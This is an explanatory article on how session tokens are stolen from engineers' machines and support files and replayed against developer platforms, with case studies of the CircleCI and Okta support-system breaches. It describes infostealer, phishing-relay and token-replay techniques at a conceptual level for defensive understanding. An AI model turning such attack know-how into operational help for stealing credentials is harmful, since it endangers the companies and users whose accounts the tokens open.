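# Stolen session tokens from an engineer's laptop as a way into developer platforms

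## How a login becomes a session token, and how the token is stolen

A session token is a piece of data, often a browser cookie, that a service issues after a user logs in and then accepts in place of a new login, so that the user does not have to log in again on every page. Someone who copies the token can usually act as that user from another computer without the password or the second factor, such as a code from a phone or the touch of a hardware key. This is known as token replay.

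A software engineer's sessions are more useful to a thief than most people's because engineers work on developer platforms, which are shared services that store, build, test or deploy code for many customers. GitHub stores code, for example, and CircleCI builds and tests it. A platform that deploys code has to log in to the customer's cloud account, so customers give it passwords and keys to keep. SC Media's *GitHub tokens used to breach cloud environments* reports a finding by Wiz, a cloud security company, that 73% of organisations keep cloud credentials in GitHub's store of secrets for automated jobs. In December 2022 an intruder used one CircleCI engineer's session to reach the secrets of CircleCI's customers. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists at least nine platforms that disclosed security incidents in October 2026 alone, though the list doesn't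 show that stolen sessions caused them.

Companies defend themselves with hardware security keys, sessions tied to one machine, and sessions that expire quickly. How much each of these helps depends on how the token is created and where it goes afterwards.

### One engineer's morning

An engineer opens the website of her company's build service. Her browser has no session there, so the build service redirects it to the company's identity provider, commonly Okta or Google Workspace, which checks who users are and confirms their identity to other applications. She types her password and completes the second factor. The identity provider then sets a cookie in her browser, which is the first session token.

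The build service still needs proof of who she is. The identity provider supplies it in a short sign-on message, signed with a private key, that contains her identity, the name of the application it is meant for and an expiry time. Two standards, SAML and OpenID Connect, define the format. Her browser delivers the message to the build service. In the usual form of OpenID Connect, the browser instead delivers a one-time code, which the build service exchanges for the message. The build service checks the signature and sets its own cookie in her browser. From then on, it normally checks only that cookie, without contacting the identity provider.

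Half an hour later she opens the company's code store, which also redirects her browser to the identity provider. This time the browser already has the identity provider's cookie and sends it along, so the identity provider signs a second message without prompting her. This arrangement, in which one login opens many of a company's applications, is called single sign-on (SSO). It makes the identity provider's cookie much more useful to a thief than the build service's cookie, which opens only the build service. With the identity provider's cookie, a thief can open every application she may use, including ones she has not visited that day, unless an application requires a fresh login.

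Then she turns to the command line, where she types instructions to programs. A command-line tool cannot use her browser's cookies, so it typically opens a browser window in which she approves its access. It then receives a token through OAuth, a standard for letting a program act on an account without learning the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) gives a sample response containing an access token that works for 3,600 seconds and a refresh token, which the program can trade for a new access token when the old one expires. The tool saves both tokens on her disk. OAuth also connects websites to each other. If she permits the build service to read the company's code, a permission called an OAuth grant, the build service holds a token on its own servers, where nothing she does to her laptop will affect it.

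Some of these tokens last far longer than a working day. The cloud token lifetimes below come from IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026), which summarizes research by Wiz. AWS is Amazon's cloud.

| On the laptop by ten o'clock | What it opens | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider's cookie | Any application she may use through SSO | As the company has set it |
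| Build service's cookie | The build service | As the build service has set it |
| Temporary AWS credentials | The company's AWS account, with her rights | 1 to 12 hours |
| AWS sign-on token in a cache file | Fresh temporary AWS credentials | Typically up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud refresh token | Fresh access tokens for Google's cloud | Generally until an administrator revokes it |

Whether a thief can read these files directly depends on how the tools are configured. According to IntelFusions, GitHub's command-line tool stores its token in plain text only if the computer has no keyring (an encrypted store run by the operating system), while GitLab's does so unless the user sets an option.

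### Why a copy works as well as the original

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use, is mostly stateless, which means that nothing in the protocol connects one request to the one before. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), the standard for cookies, shows how a server can connect them. In its example, the server sends the browser a session identifier named SID with the value 31d4d96e407aad42, and the browser returns that value with every later request. The server looks it up to find whose session it is. Some services put the user's identity and permissions into the token and sign it, in a format called a JSON web token, so that any of their servers can check it without a lookup.

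In either case, the service ordinarily checks the token, not the person or machine that sent it. Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same way as any other holder, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. Their standard concerns OAuth tokens, but an ordinary session cookie works the same way. Device binding ties a session to a key locked inside one machine, in an attempt to make the token useless without that key.

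Two-factor authentication offers little help after login. One web page can set off dozens of requests, and nobody would type a code for each, so the service checks the second factor once and then accepts the cookie as proof that the user passed. A thief who presents the cookie therefore looks like a user who has already passed the check (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*). *MFAz* (Chekole, Halim and Zhou, 2025) likewise explains that multi-factor authentication cannot prevent session hijacking because it happens after authentication. A service can choose to require new proof of identity before a sensitive action.

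### Malware on the machine

An infostealer is malware that copies saved passwords, cookies, tokens and keys from a computer and sends them to an attacker. It usually arrives inside something the victim chose to install. Okta describes a Windows machine whose user had downloaded a doctored copy of the strategy game Hearts of Iron IV. Wiz found files with names like Roblox.exe and Valorant SkinChanger.exe, and inferred that attackers target developers' personal computers, which often have weaker protection than company ones. The files seem weak evidence of targeting, since they would also catch teenagers who play these games. TechRadar's *'This marks a sophisticated evolution'* gives clearer evidence, from a campaign uncovered by the security company Trend Micro. The criminals published fake Apple Support conversations through the chat-sharing feature of the AI assistant Claude, bought Google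 adverts for them, and tricked developers on Macs into pasting malicious commands.

An infostealer generally has the same access to files as the user who started it. It searches the browser's stored cookies, other data that websites keep in the browser, and the folders where command-line tools save their tokens, then sends what it finds to the thief. The thief loads the cookies into a browser on another computer. Okta describes "anti-detect" browsers built for this, with fields for the stolen session and for a proxy, a relay that makes the traffic appear to come from somewhere plausible. This helps avoid the alarms that some services raise when a user seems to move between countries in minutes. Malware can also stay on the laptop and act through the victim's live session, which is called on-device misuse and doesn't require any token to leave the machine.

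The standard protections for cookies do not stop an infostealer from taking them. An encrypted connection hides the cookie from people listening on the network, but the browser on the user's machine has it in usable form. The cookie standard also provides two flags. Secure restricts the browser to sending the cookie over encrypted connections, and HttpOnly keeps it away from scripts running in a web page. Both flags are instructions to the browser, so they do not restrict an infostealer, which is a separate program that reads the browser's data from outside. Okta notes that malware can steal refresh tokens even when HttpOnly guards them against malicious scripts in a page.

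The flags were designed to stop a different kind of attacker. For *Shepherd*, Jonker, Kalkman and colleagues (2018) built a program that logged in to 6,273 websites automatically, and found that 2,579 of them were open to simple session hijacking because a login cookie lacked the Secure flag. Their logins came from BugMeNot, a password-sharing site that excludes banks and pay-per-view sites, so the proportion can't be generalized to the whole web, but it shows that eavesdropping was a real concern. Chekole and colleagues accept that modern encryption and the two flags make a session identifier harder to obtain, but add that neither helps once an attacker has one.

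In 2024, Google introduced App-Bound Encryption, a Chrome feature that encrypts sensitive browser data to protect it from infostealer malware. Okta reports that the malware's developers quickly found ways around it. This is unsurprising because the browser must decrypt a cookie to send it, and malware on the same computer can try to imitate the browser or read the cookie after decryption.

### Relayed logins and leaked tokens

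An attacker can also get a session without touching the engineer's laptop. In adversary-in-the-middle phishing, the engineer follows a link to an address that resembles her identity provider's. The attacker's server at that address fetches the real login page, shows it to her, and passes the password she types to the identity provider. When the identity provider requests a second factor, the server relays the request to her and sends her code back. The identity provider then issues its cookie to the computer that completed the login, which is the attacker's. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because she has a properly encrypted connection to the attacker's server, and the server has another to the identity provider.

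The relay gives the attacker less than an infostealer would, because it captures only one new session and not the token files on the laptop or the cookies of other services. If that session is at an identity provider, though, the attacker can use single sign-on to open sessions on many other services.

Other tokens leak without any attack on the engineer. Programs record their activity in logs, and those records can include tokens. Jones and Hardt advise against putting a bearer token in a web address because the address is very likely to be logged. Engineers also paste keys into code, and the keys remain in the code store's history after someone deletes the line. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* covers 10,616 AWS keys that had surfaced in public places, such as code histories and build logs, over the previous four years. When the company retested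 them on 10 August 2026, 88% still worked, and the median age of the working keys was five years. Truffle Security sells software that finds leaked keys and timed the study to a product launch. Its figures are also for long-lived keys and are weak evidence about session tokens, which have often expired by the time a stranger reads them in an old log.

### The trade in stolen sessions

Criminals can rent an infostealer for as little as a few hundred dollars a month, IntelFusions reports. They sell what it collects as "logs", each containing the data from one infected machine. Vendors give some logs away to attract subscribers, according to Okta, and buyers have software that picks out the sessions for a chosen service. Trend Micro's *From Stealers to Systems* describes markets that increasingly resemble organised trading platforms, where software is taking over the sorting and checking that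 people used to do by hand. The Hacker News' *New VOLTA Infostealer Uses Claude, Gemini, and Kimi AI to Rank Victims* (November 2026) described malware that uses several language models to rank stolen data by the money it could bring in, and that sends the assessments to its operators over Telegram. An engineer's build-service cookie could once have gone unnoticed among thousands of shopping accounts, but automatic ranking presumably makes that less likely.

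Nearly all the figures on this trade come from companies that sell protection against it, and those companies count different things. *Infostealers Harvest 1.7 Billion Credentials in Six Months* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a count by Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company, for the first half of 2026. The count gives a sense of scale, but it includes passwords and does not show how many live sessions were traded.

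Okta's researchers searched a batch of free logs for authentication tokens, focusing on AI services. The logs, released on a Telegram channel on 2 August 2026, covered 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries.

| Provider | Unique session tokens | Unexpired on 2 August | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
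| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 |
| Cursor (a code editor with AI) | 32 | 16 | 26 |

Most of OpenAI's tokens had a different, encrypted format, which Okta counted separately. It found 2,937 encrypted tokens, most of them OpenAI's. A thief can replay an encrypted token without being able to read it.

An unexpired token may no longer work. A service can cancel a session before its expiry date, and Okta notes that a company might have locked the account or might accept connections only from its own network addresses. Okta's conclusion that most of the machines held AI-related tokens also appears to rely on Google tokens, which cover everything from email to cloud computing. Anthropic tokens were on about 7% of machines. The researchers saw no stolen sessions for Okta's own service in the batch. Okta's report recommends a product the company sells for detecting hijacked sessions. Even with these caveats,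 thousands of apparently current tokens is a lot for one free sample.

Wiz's research is more relevant to developer platforms because it covers the keys and tokens that engineers use. The data come from NordStellar, a company that collects authentication data stolen from infected machines and supplies it to Wiz's customers. According to IntelFusions, AWS credentials made up 46% of the stolen secrets and Google Cloud credentials 13%. Various GitHub tokens made up roughly 10%, and AI platform credentials about 5%, mostly OpenAI keys. Three malware families, Lumma, RedLine and Vidar, accounted for 85.7% of the incidents. Around half of all infostealer families now collect GitHub credentials.

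These percentages are shares of the secrets that NordStellar's and Wiz's tools detected, not of victims or break-ins. One engineer's laptop may hold a dozen AWS keys and a single GitHub token, and the token may do more harm. The percentages also don't show how many infected machines belong to companies. Flare's *2026 State of Enterprise Infostealer Identity Exposure* offers a closer measure: the proportion of the logs it examined that included access to a corporate identity provider rose from about 6% in January 2024 to nearly 14% in November 2025. Flare is also a security vendor, but a rise of that size within one company's data is harder to attribute to marketing than a single large number would be.

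Malware is also getting better at finding engineers' credentials. *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a program that searches 469 places for credentials, including the settings of build systems, cloud tools and AI tools. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) describes another that first targeted browsers and cryptocurrency wallets and has since added the files of Claude, Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and other assistants. Symantec, which analysed it, warned that the assistants' tokens can expose the code repositories, cloud services and build pipelines connected to the developer's account. If an assistant has permission to change code and start a build, its token may give a thief the same permission.

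### Stolen Claude sessions in August 2026

In late August 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, emailed some of its customers to explain why it had signed them out. Someone had used common infostealers to copy Claude login sessions from the customers' own computers and was using up their paid allowance. The emails describe no intrusion into Anthropic's systems or its employees' accounts. According to Zorz, Anthropic named Vidar, Lumma and RedLine, the three infostealers that dominate Wiz's data, along with StealC and Acreed on Windows and Atomic Stealer on a small number of Macs. One customer traced the infection to a pirated game.

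According to the email, which Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) quotes, customers might have seen their usage limits seem to refill and then drain while they were not using Claude. Malwarebytes, which sells anti-malware software, thinks the likely motive was free use of the models, but adds that a thief could also have triggered purchases on accounts set to buy more credit automatically. Paubox notes that Anthropic has not disclosed how many accounts the thief used.

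Anthropic ended the stolen sessions, removed saved payment cards and refunded unauthorised charges. It also told customers to remove the malware before logging in again, because a login on a machine that still has the infostealer creates a new cookie that the same thief can collect (Engadget, *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers*). Anthropic offers a button that logs an account out of all browsers, phones and desktop applications, but its help page gives a separate procedure for Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Customers remove Claude Code's authorisation tokens one at a time on another settings page.

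## The CircleCI intrusion, from one laptop to customers' secrets

CircleCI's build service had more than a million users in January 2023, according to SC Media (2023). Customers store many of the tokens and keys they give it as environment variables, which are named settings that CircleCI passes to the program running a build.

Most of the public evidence about the breach comes from an incident report that CircleCI (2023) published on 13 January, nine days after it first warned its customers. The report gives these dates:

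| Date | Event | Days since infection |
|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2022 | Malware infects an engineer's laptop | 0 |
| 19 December | The intruder explores CircleCI's systems | 3 |
| 22 December | The intruder copies customers' data, the last activity on record | 6 |
| 29 December | A customer reports suspicious use of its GitHub token | 13 |
| 31 December | CircleCI starts replacing every customer's GitHub token | 15 |
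| 4 January 2023 | CircleCI identifies the way in and closes the engineer's account | 19 |

The intruder stole the data within six days of infecting the laptop. CircleCI first learned of a problem a week later and took another six days to trace the intrusion to the engineer's account and close it.

### From the laptop to the production systems

The intruder first used malware on the engineer's laptop to steal the engineer's session. CircleCI's antivirus software did not detect it. The company later set up its antivirus and device-management tools to block the malware's specific behaviour, so the tools could apparently recognise it once they were configured to look for it.

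The laptop was almost certainly a Mac, although CircleCI does not state this. The company asked customers to search for a file called PTX-Player.dmg, an application called PTX.app and two log files in /private/tmp. A .dmg file is a disk image, commonly used to distribute Mac software, and macOS keeps temporary files in /private/tmp. Both log files' names begin with a dot, which hides them from ordinary folder listings.

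The malware stole a session cookie for CircleCI's single sign-on. The engineer had already passed two-factor authentication in that session, so the intruder did not have to. CircleCI says the cookie let the intruder impersonate the engineer from a remote location, which makes this a case of token replay. It listed eight IP addresses the intruder had used, and named three data-centre companies and Mullvad, a VPN service that hides its users' addresses. CircleCI doesn't mention any alarm from its own systems when someone used the engineer's session from those addresses.

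The stolen session was especially valuable because the engineer's regular duties included generating production access tokens, which open the live systems that serve customers. By impersonating the engineer, the intruder could generate them too. CircleCI's account implies that its own systems issued these tokens to someone who appeared to be an authorised engineer, so they would have passed any authenticity check. The Daily Swig's *How the build pipeline was compromised* therefore seems mistaken in calling them forged, since an attacker makes a forged token without the issuer, and a system that checks tokens properly will reject it.

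This kind of token is a derived credential, meaning another token or key that someone obtains through a session. It may keep working after the session ends. The intruder used production access to copy customers' environment variables, tokens and keys from some of CircleCI's databases.

### Why encryption did not protect the secrets

CircleCI had encrypted all the stolen data while it was stored, which is called encryption at rest. This protects data from a thief who steals a disk or copies a backup without getting the key, but this intruder also took encryption keys from a running process.

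The intruder could reach the encryption keys because the service needs them to run. A build service has to present a customer's actual access key to the customer's cloud provider, so it must decrypt that key whenever a build needs it. It can't store the key in an irreversible form, as a website can with passwords, which the site only has to check for a match. An ordinary program holds the encryption key in the computer's memory while decrypting data, and someone with enough rights on that computer can read the memory. CircleCI doesn't explain how the intruder got those rights, but the production access tokens are the obvious candidate.

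Some companies keep encryption keys in a separate hardware device that decrypts data without ever releasing the key. Such a device would have stopped the intruder from taking the keys, but it probably would not have protected the secrets, because an intruder who controls the program can send the device one secret after another to decrypt. This is slower than decrypting with stolen keys, and it leaves a trail of requests that someone might notice.

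CircleCI wrote only that the keys enabled the intruder to "potentially access the encrypted data". Other evidence suggests that the intruder did read some of it. SC Media reports that Daniel Hückmann, a security researcher, said on 4 January that he was investigating a decoy AWS key that had been used on 27 December. A decoy key exists only to raise an alarm when somebody tries it. Hückmann also published an internet address he linked to the misuse of AWS credentials stored in CircleCI. If the decoy came from the stolen data, someone had decrypted that data and begun trying the keys in it within five days of the theft.

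### A customer noticed first

The customer who contacted CircleCI on 29 December had seen suspicious activity involving its GitHub OAuth token. CircleCI held such tokens so it could work with customers' code on GitHub. It confirmed the next day that an intruder had the token. It later advised customers to check GitHub's audit logs for unexpected commands, giving the example of one that downloads a repository as a zip file. This suggests that the intruder had been copying code, although CircleCI doesn't say so.

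An outsider was also the first to notice a similar theft in April 2022 from Heroku, a service that runs web applications. An intruder downloaded customers' GitHub tokens from a Heroku database, and GitHub's security team alerted Heroku, according to Gergely (2023), in *CircleCI’s unnoticed holiday security breach*. Outsiders repeatedly notice first because a thief uses a stolen token at the service it gives access to, so the evidence appears in that service's logs, and the platform that lost the token may see nothing further. After its breach, CircleCI gave all its customers access to its audit logs, but recommended that they concentrate on the logs of the systems whose secrets they had stored with CircleCI.

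The first warning came on 29 December, earlier than Gergely thought. He guessed that CircleCI had found out on 2 or 3 January, and suspected that the holidays had delayed the discovery. He also pointed out that the company had laid off 17% of its staff on 7 December. CircleCI did not answer when he asked whether any of those laid off worked in security, and he drew no conclusion from the timing.

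CircleCI warned its customers at 02:30 UTC on 5 January, which was the evening of the 4th in California. By then it had known for about five days that an intruder had one customer's token, and it had been replacing other customers' tokens for nearly as long. It says it was not yet clear whether other customers were affected. In hindsight, warning everyone on 31 December was the smaller risk, even though it would have alarmed a great many people over one stolen token. Customers had no reason to replace their own keys until CircleCI told them, and the decoy suggests that someone was already trying those keys.

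CircleCI's chief technology officer, Zuber (2023), told customers in *CircleCI security alert* to search their logs from 21 December onwards. The report of 13 January moved the starting date back to 16 December, so customers who had acted quickly had to search again. The original date probably added little risk, since the intruder copied the secrets on 22 December and could hardly have used them earlier.

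### What customers had to replace

CircleCI told customers to rotate every secret they had stored with it, which means to issue a new one and cancel the old. The list in Zuber's alert covers:

- OAuth tokens for GitHub and Bitbucket, another code store
- API tokens, which let programs control CircleCI, for projects and for individual users
- environment variables, both those of single projects and those that several projects share
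- SSH keys, which open code stores and servers
- tokens for runners, which are customers' own machines that carry out builds for CircleCI

Zuber told customers to rotate keys "at the source", because deleting a secret from CircleCI did not disable it. An AWS key, for example, works until someone cancels it at AWS. Leonid Belkind, chief technology officer of the software company Torq, explained to SC Media why this is difficult. For each credential, a company has to find out who may replace it, disable it on the system it belongs to, issue a new one with exactly the same permissions, and add the new one to CircleCI.

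Some customers did not know which secrets they had stored with CircleCI. On 5 January, CircleCI released a tool that lists a customer's secrets. In March it extended the tool to find secrets that its website might not show, such as those of projects that customers had renamed, or had deleted from GitHub but not from CircleCI. One fast-growing company that Gergely spoke to shut down all its automated builds while it replaced its secrets, then spent a few days building a system to automate future replacements. Grafana Labs (2023), which makes monitoring software, had already stopped using CircleCI for its builds but still had to replace or cancel any secrets it might have left there.

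The British Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) describes a shared platform on which teams had created accounts for CircleCI to deploy their software. Some of these accounts could read every secret in their own section of the platform, and teams had also shared accounts between sections. The ministry decided to replace every secret on the platform in five phases, starting with the accounts it had named after CircleCI. The repair took about four weeks. The report gives the time as 673 hours and 34 minutes, but its own start and end times are 24 hours closer together than that.

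A software company signs its programs with a private key so that customers' computers can check where they came from, and a thief with the key can make malware pass that check. In *HCSEC-2023-01* (2023), HashiCorp, which makes tools for managing cloud systems, lists its signing keys for Linux, Windows and Apple software among the secrets it replaced. It cancelled the Windows key on 5 January, but cancelling the Apple certificate at once would have made all the software signed with it stop working the next time a customer opened it. The company therefore gave users about 90 days to download newly signed versions and cancelled the certificate on 24 April, 110 days after CircleCI's warning. It had to treat the certificate as exposed during that time, but it found no sign of misuse.

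The monitoring company Datadog (2023) found that it had stored an old Linux signing key in CircleCI together with the key's passphrase. A thief could have used them to build a package that appeared to come from Datadog, but would also have needed to place it in a software repository that a victim's computers used. SecurityWeek's *CircleCI Hacked via Malware on Employee Laptop* (2023) describes the key as compromised, but Datadog said only that it might have leaked.

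By 13 January, when CircleCI published its report, fewer than five customers had told it of intrusions into their other systems. The true number could be considerably higher, because other customers may not have noticed or reported intrusions, and CircleCI acknowledged that it could not tell whether the intruder had used the stolen secrets elsewhere.

### The order in which CircleCI closed access

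CircleCI began replacing customers' GitHub tokens on 31 December. On 4 January it secured its own systems. It then warned customers and cancelled or replaced the other tokens it controlled.

| Time (UTC) | What CircleCI cancelled or replaced |
|---|---|
| 4 January, 16:35 | All access for the engineer's account |
| 4 January, 18:30 | Production access for nearly all employees |
| 4 January, 22:30 | All production machines that the intruder might have reached |
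| 5 January, 03:26 | Project API tokens |
| 6 January, 05:00 | Personal API tokens created before 5 January |
| 6 January, 10:15 | Bitbucket tokens, with the help of Bitbucket's owner, Atlassian |
| 7 January, 07:30 | The last of the GitHub OAuth tokens |

Closing the engineer's account probably did not prevent any data theft, because CircleCI has no record of the intruder in its production systems after 22 December. By January the danger came from the copied secrets. The GitHub tokens took the longest to replace, even though GitHub raised its limit on how many automated requests CircleCI could make. The last of them may have remained valid for 16 days after the theft. CircleCI could not cancel its customers' AWS keys, so it arranged for AWS to email the affected customers a list of keys to replace. AWS finished sending these emails by 12 January.

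### Remedies

CircleCI restricted production access to a small number of employees. For those who kept it, the company added step-up authentication, which requires users to prove their identity again before a sensitive action. CircleCI said this would help even if a thief had stolen a session that had already passed two-factor authentication. It also set up alerts for the behaviour it had seen in this attack. Its plans included "reducing session trust", which it did not define, and making employees' permissions more temporary so that a stolen token would be less useful.

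Other changes were meant to limit the damage a thief could do with customers' secrets. CircleCI planned to replace customers' OAuth tokens automatically at regular intervals, and to move to another kind of GitHub connection that allows narrower permissions. It also encouraged customers to use OpenID Connect, the sign-on standard, for their builds. The build presents a short-lived signed message to the cloud provider, which gives it temporary credentials. The customer therefore stores no permanent cloud key at CircleCI, and an intruder who copied the database would not find one. An intruder who controlled CircleCI's production systems might still obtain these signed messages, but would have to keep that access to continue getting them.

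CircleCI also suggested that customers accept connections only from its published IP addresses, which would have blocked a thief who tried a stolen key from a rented server. Customers could also run builds on their own machines. Buildkite, a competitor, had built its whole service this way, so it stores neither its customers' code nor their secrets. Its chief executive, Keith Pitt, told Gergely that a bad breach of a build service is "basically game over". A platform that doesn't hold customers' secrets can't lose them all at once, though Pitt's company had a commercial interest in making this argument.

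In its report, CircleCI said that although the attacker had exploited one employee's laptop, "a security incident is a systems failure". The facts support this, since the engineer had passed two-factor authentication and had a legitimate reason to generate production tokens, and the company's antivirus software had missed the malware. According to The Daily Swig, some security specialists criticised CircleCI for weak controls on access to production, but the general response to the report was favourable and others praised its openness.

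### What CircleCI has not disclosed

CircleCI has not said how the malware reached the laptop. The file name, PTX-Player, suggests a fake media player that the engineer chose to install, but a file name is weak evidence. The company also hasn't said how many customers' secrets were in the databases the intruder copied. It told everyone who had stored secrets during the period to assume the intruder had them.

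The length of the engineer's session is also unknown. If a cookie from 16 December still worked on the 22nd, the session lasted at least six days. But CircleCI doesn't say when the cookie was stolen, and the malware may have stayed active and collected a newer one each time the engineer logged in. Production tokens from the 19th might also have worked on the 22nd without any session. It is therefore hard to judge whether shorter sessions would have stopped the theft of customers' secrets. They could have helped if the intruder depended on one old cookie, but much less if the malware kept sending new ones.

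CircleCI did not name the second factor either. This matters less, because the malware stole a session that was already past that check.

### Who was responsible

CircleCI did not name the intruder. A year later, in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *North Korea Threat Landscape Update* (2024), Microsoft analyst Matthew Kennedy said Microsoft attributes the breach to Jade Sleet, its name for a North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency. The US government calls the group TraderTraitor. Kennedy said the group had gone through CircleCI to reach the company's customers, as it had done with JumpCloud, a company that manages logins and devices. His claim is somewhat credible because Microsoft had followed the group closely, but he gave no evidence for it.

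Some of the known facts fit an attack by Jade Sleet. GitHub's *Security alert* (2023) describes a campaign in which the group posed as developers or recruiters and persuaded employees of technology companies to run malicious software, some of it disguised as media players. GitHub says the group also targets companies that supply cryptocurrency firms. But malware is often disguised as a media player, and GitHub doesn't mention CircleCI.

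Other security companies have added little evidence. Wiz's *CircleCI incident* (2023) lists the Microsoft podcast as a reference but offers no evidence of its own. Wiz's *TraderTraitor*, a long profile of the group, covers the breach at JumpCloud but not the one at CircleCI. The security company Mandiant investigated the intrusion at one victim of the JumpCloud breach and reached its own attribution. No such investigation is public for CircleCI.

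Jade Sleet has used similar methods since. According to Wiz's profile, in 2024 the group used stolen session cookies to enter Ginco, a cryptocurrency company, and then stole about $308 million. In February 2025 it took AWS session tokens from a developer's Mac at Safe{Wallet}, whose software the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit used, and stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit. However, both thefts came after CircleCI published its account, and many other criminals steal sessions. Jade Sleet is the best available guess for the CircleCI intrusion, but the public evidence is too limited to establish the attribution.

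## Okta's support system, where customers had uploaded their own session tokens

In autumn 2023, an intruder in Okta's customer support system found session tokens in files that customers' administrators had uploaded. The intruder did not have to infect a laptop to get them, as the CircleCI intruder had to do for one engineer's session. Because Okta is an identity provider, the tokens gave access to the systems that control who can log in to everything else at those companies.

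### How a live cookie gets into a support file

A HAR (HTTP Archive) file records the traffic between a browser and a website. When a web application has a problem, the user opens the browser's developer tools, repeats the steps that caused it and saves the recording for a support engineer. According to Johnson's *Introducing HAR Sanitizer*, the file can contain every address the browser requested, the headers and cookies it sent, the content that came back and the timing of each step. Collecting all this by hand would take dozens of steps. Okta's support staff routinely ask customers for HAR files, according to *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* by David Bradbury, who was Okta's chief security officer.

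Suppose an administrator finds that her list of user groups won't load. She records the fault, and the file contains many entries like this invented one, which is shortened:

```
{
  "startedDateTime": "2023-10-02T09:14:07Z",
  "request": {
    "method": "GET",
    "url": "https://login.example.com/admin/groups",
    "headers": [
      { "name": "Accept", "value": "application/json" },
      { "name": "Cookie", "value": "sid=7Qk2-invented-x91" }
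    ]
  },
  "response": { "status": 500 }
}
```

The support engineer wants the status at the end, which shows that the server failed, but the cookie line contains the administrator's session token. The developer tools record the token in readable form, so anyone who opens the file can replay it until the session ends. The administrator has to be logged in to reproduce the fault, so the token is usually live when she uploads the file.

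### A password in a personal Google account

The intruder got into the support system through a service account, an account meant for a program instead of a person. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) explains that the account could view and update customers' support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to Chrome with a personal Google profile on a laptop that Okta managed, and the service account's username and password were saved in the employee's personal Google account. Okta thinks the intruder most likely broke into that Google account or one of the employee's own devices. Chrome can copy saved passwords to every device where a user has signed in, so the password could have leaked from a home computer that Okta could not monitor.

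Service accounts usually fall outside the login controls that apply to employees. A program that runs nightly backups can't type a code from a phone or touch a hardware key, so companies can't protect its account with multi-factor authentication the way they protect a person's (KrebsOnSecurity, 2023). Dan Goodin of Ars Technica thought this was why a password alone opened Okta's service account. But he argued that Okta should have limited which internet addresses could connect to it and blocked the use of personal accounts on work machines.

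Limiting the addresses looks like the better of the two remedies. A program normally connects from known servers, while most of the addresses that Okta published for this intruder belonged to commercial VPNs. It is also odd that a browser had the password. Browsers save passwords that people type, so somebody had probably been logging in to the account by hand, and a person can complete a second factor.

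The intruder had access from 28 September to 17 October 2023 and opened files belonging to 134 customers, less than 1% of Okta's total. Some were HAR files containing session tokens, which the intruder used to take over Okta sessions at five customers. Three of the five published their own accounts of the breach: 1Password (which makes a password manager), BeyondTrust (which sells software for controlling access) and Cloudflare (which runs a network that delivers and protects websites).

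### What happened at three customers

| | 1Password | BeyondTrust | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder uses the session | 29 September | 2 October | 18 October |
| First sign of trouble | An unexpected email | Alerts about an administrator's account | Its own monitoring |
| What the intruder managed to do | Changed and activated a login connection to Google | Created a fake service account | Entered two employees' Okta accounts |
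| Okta's confirmation that it was the source | 20 October | 19 October | 19 October |

1Password noticed the intruder because they asked Okta for a list of 1Password's administrators. Okta emailed the IT employee whose session the intruder was using to say that the list was on its way, and the employee knew they had not requested it. According to 1Password's internal *Security Incident report* (2023), Okta had already refused the intruder access to the employee's personal dashboard, but the intruder could still enter the administrators' portal, where they altered and activated a connection that let Okta accept logins from Google.

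This could have been more useful than the session itself. If a company's Okta system trusts a second identity provider, someone who controls an account there may be able to log in as an employee without using the original session. Okta's support staff told 1Password that the attack resembled a known campaign that used this method. The intruder returned on 2 October and tried the Google connection, but 1Password had removed it. 1Password also shortened administrators' sessions and reduced the number of its most powerful accounts. *Okta Support System incident and 1Password* (Canahuati, 2023) reports that the company found no access to its users' data.

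BeyondTrust had stronger controls, and BeyondTrust (2023) gives the most detailed account of how they performed. On 2 October one of its administrators uploaded a HAR file at Okta support's request. Within 30 minutes someone at an IP address in Malaysia was using the administrator's session. The administrator had logged in with FIDO2, the standard behind hardware security keys, but someone using the already authenticated session did not have to repeat that check.

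The intruder then tried to open the administrators' console, but Okta blocked the attempt because BeyondTrust allowed access only from computers that it managed and that ran Okta's verification app. The main dashboard required a new login check. But Okta's API, an interface through which programs give it instructions, accepted the stolen cookie without applying the console's rule. The intruder used the API to create an account called svc_network_backup, a name chosen to resemble BeyondTrust's real service accounts.

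A monitoring product that BeyondTrust sells raised an alarm, and the company's staff disabled the new account before anyone used it. BeyondTrust's report on the breach also advertises that product, but its description of the gap in Okta's rules is more credible than a sales claim because it explains how the intruder got past BeyondTrust's own policy.

Cloudflare has published less about how it noticed the intrusion. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023), in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, write that the intruder took a token from a support ticket that a Cloudflare employee had opened, and used an administrator's session to enter Cloudflare's Okta system. Cloudflare detected this more than 24 hours before Okta warned it. Zaman and colleagues credit fast detection and the separation of Cloudflare's production systems with stopping the intruder, but they don't name the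 alert or the step at which the intruder failed.

### Why Okta took 17 days to find the account

1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta on 29 September. Okta's security team then met 1Password and BeyondTrust repeatedly, and a third customer reported a problem on 12 October. Okta disabled the service account on 17 October.

Okta first assumed that the problem was on 1Password's side. In The Record's *Okta defends 2-week gap in response to identity token theft*, Bradbury says Okta suspected malware or phishing because those are the two most common causes of session theft it sees. This was a reasonable first guess, but it became much weaker on 2 October, when BeyondTrust reported a similar attack that had started half an hour after an upload to Okta.

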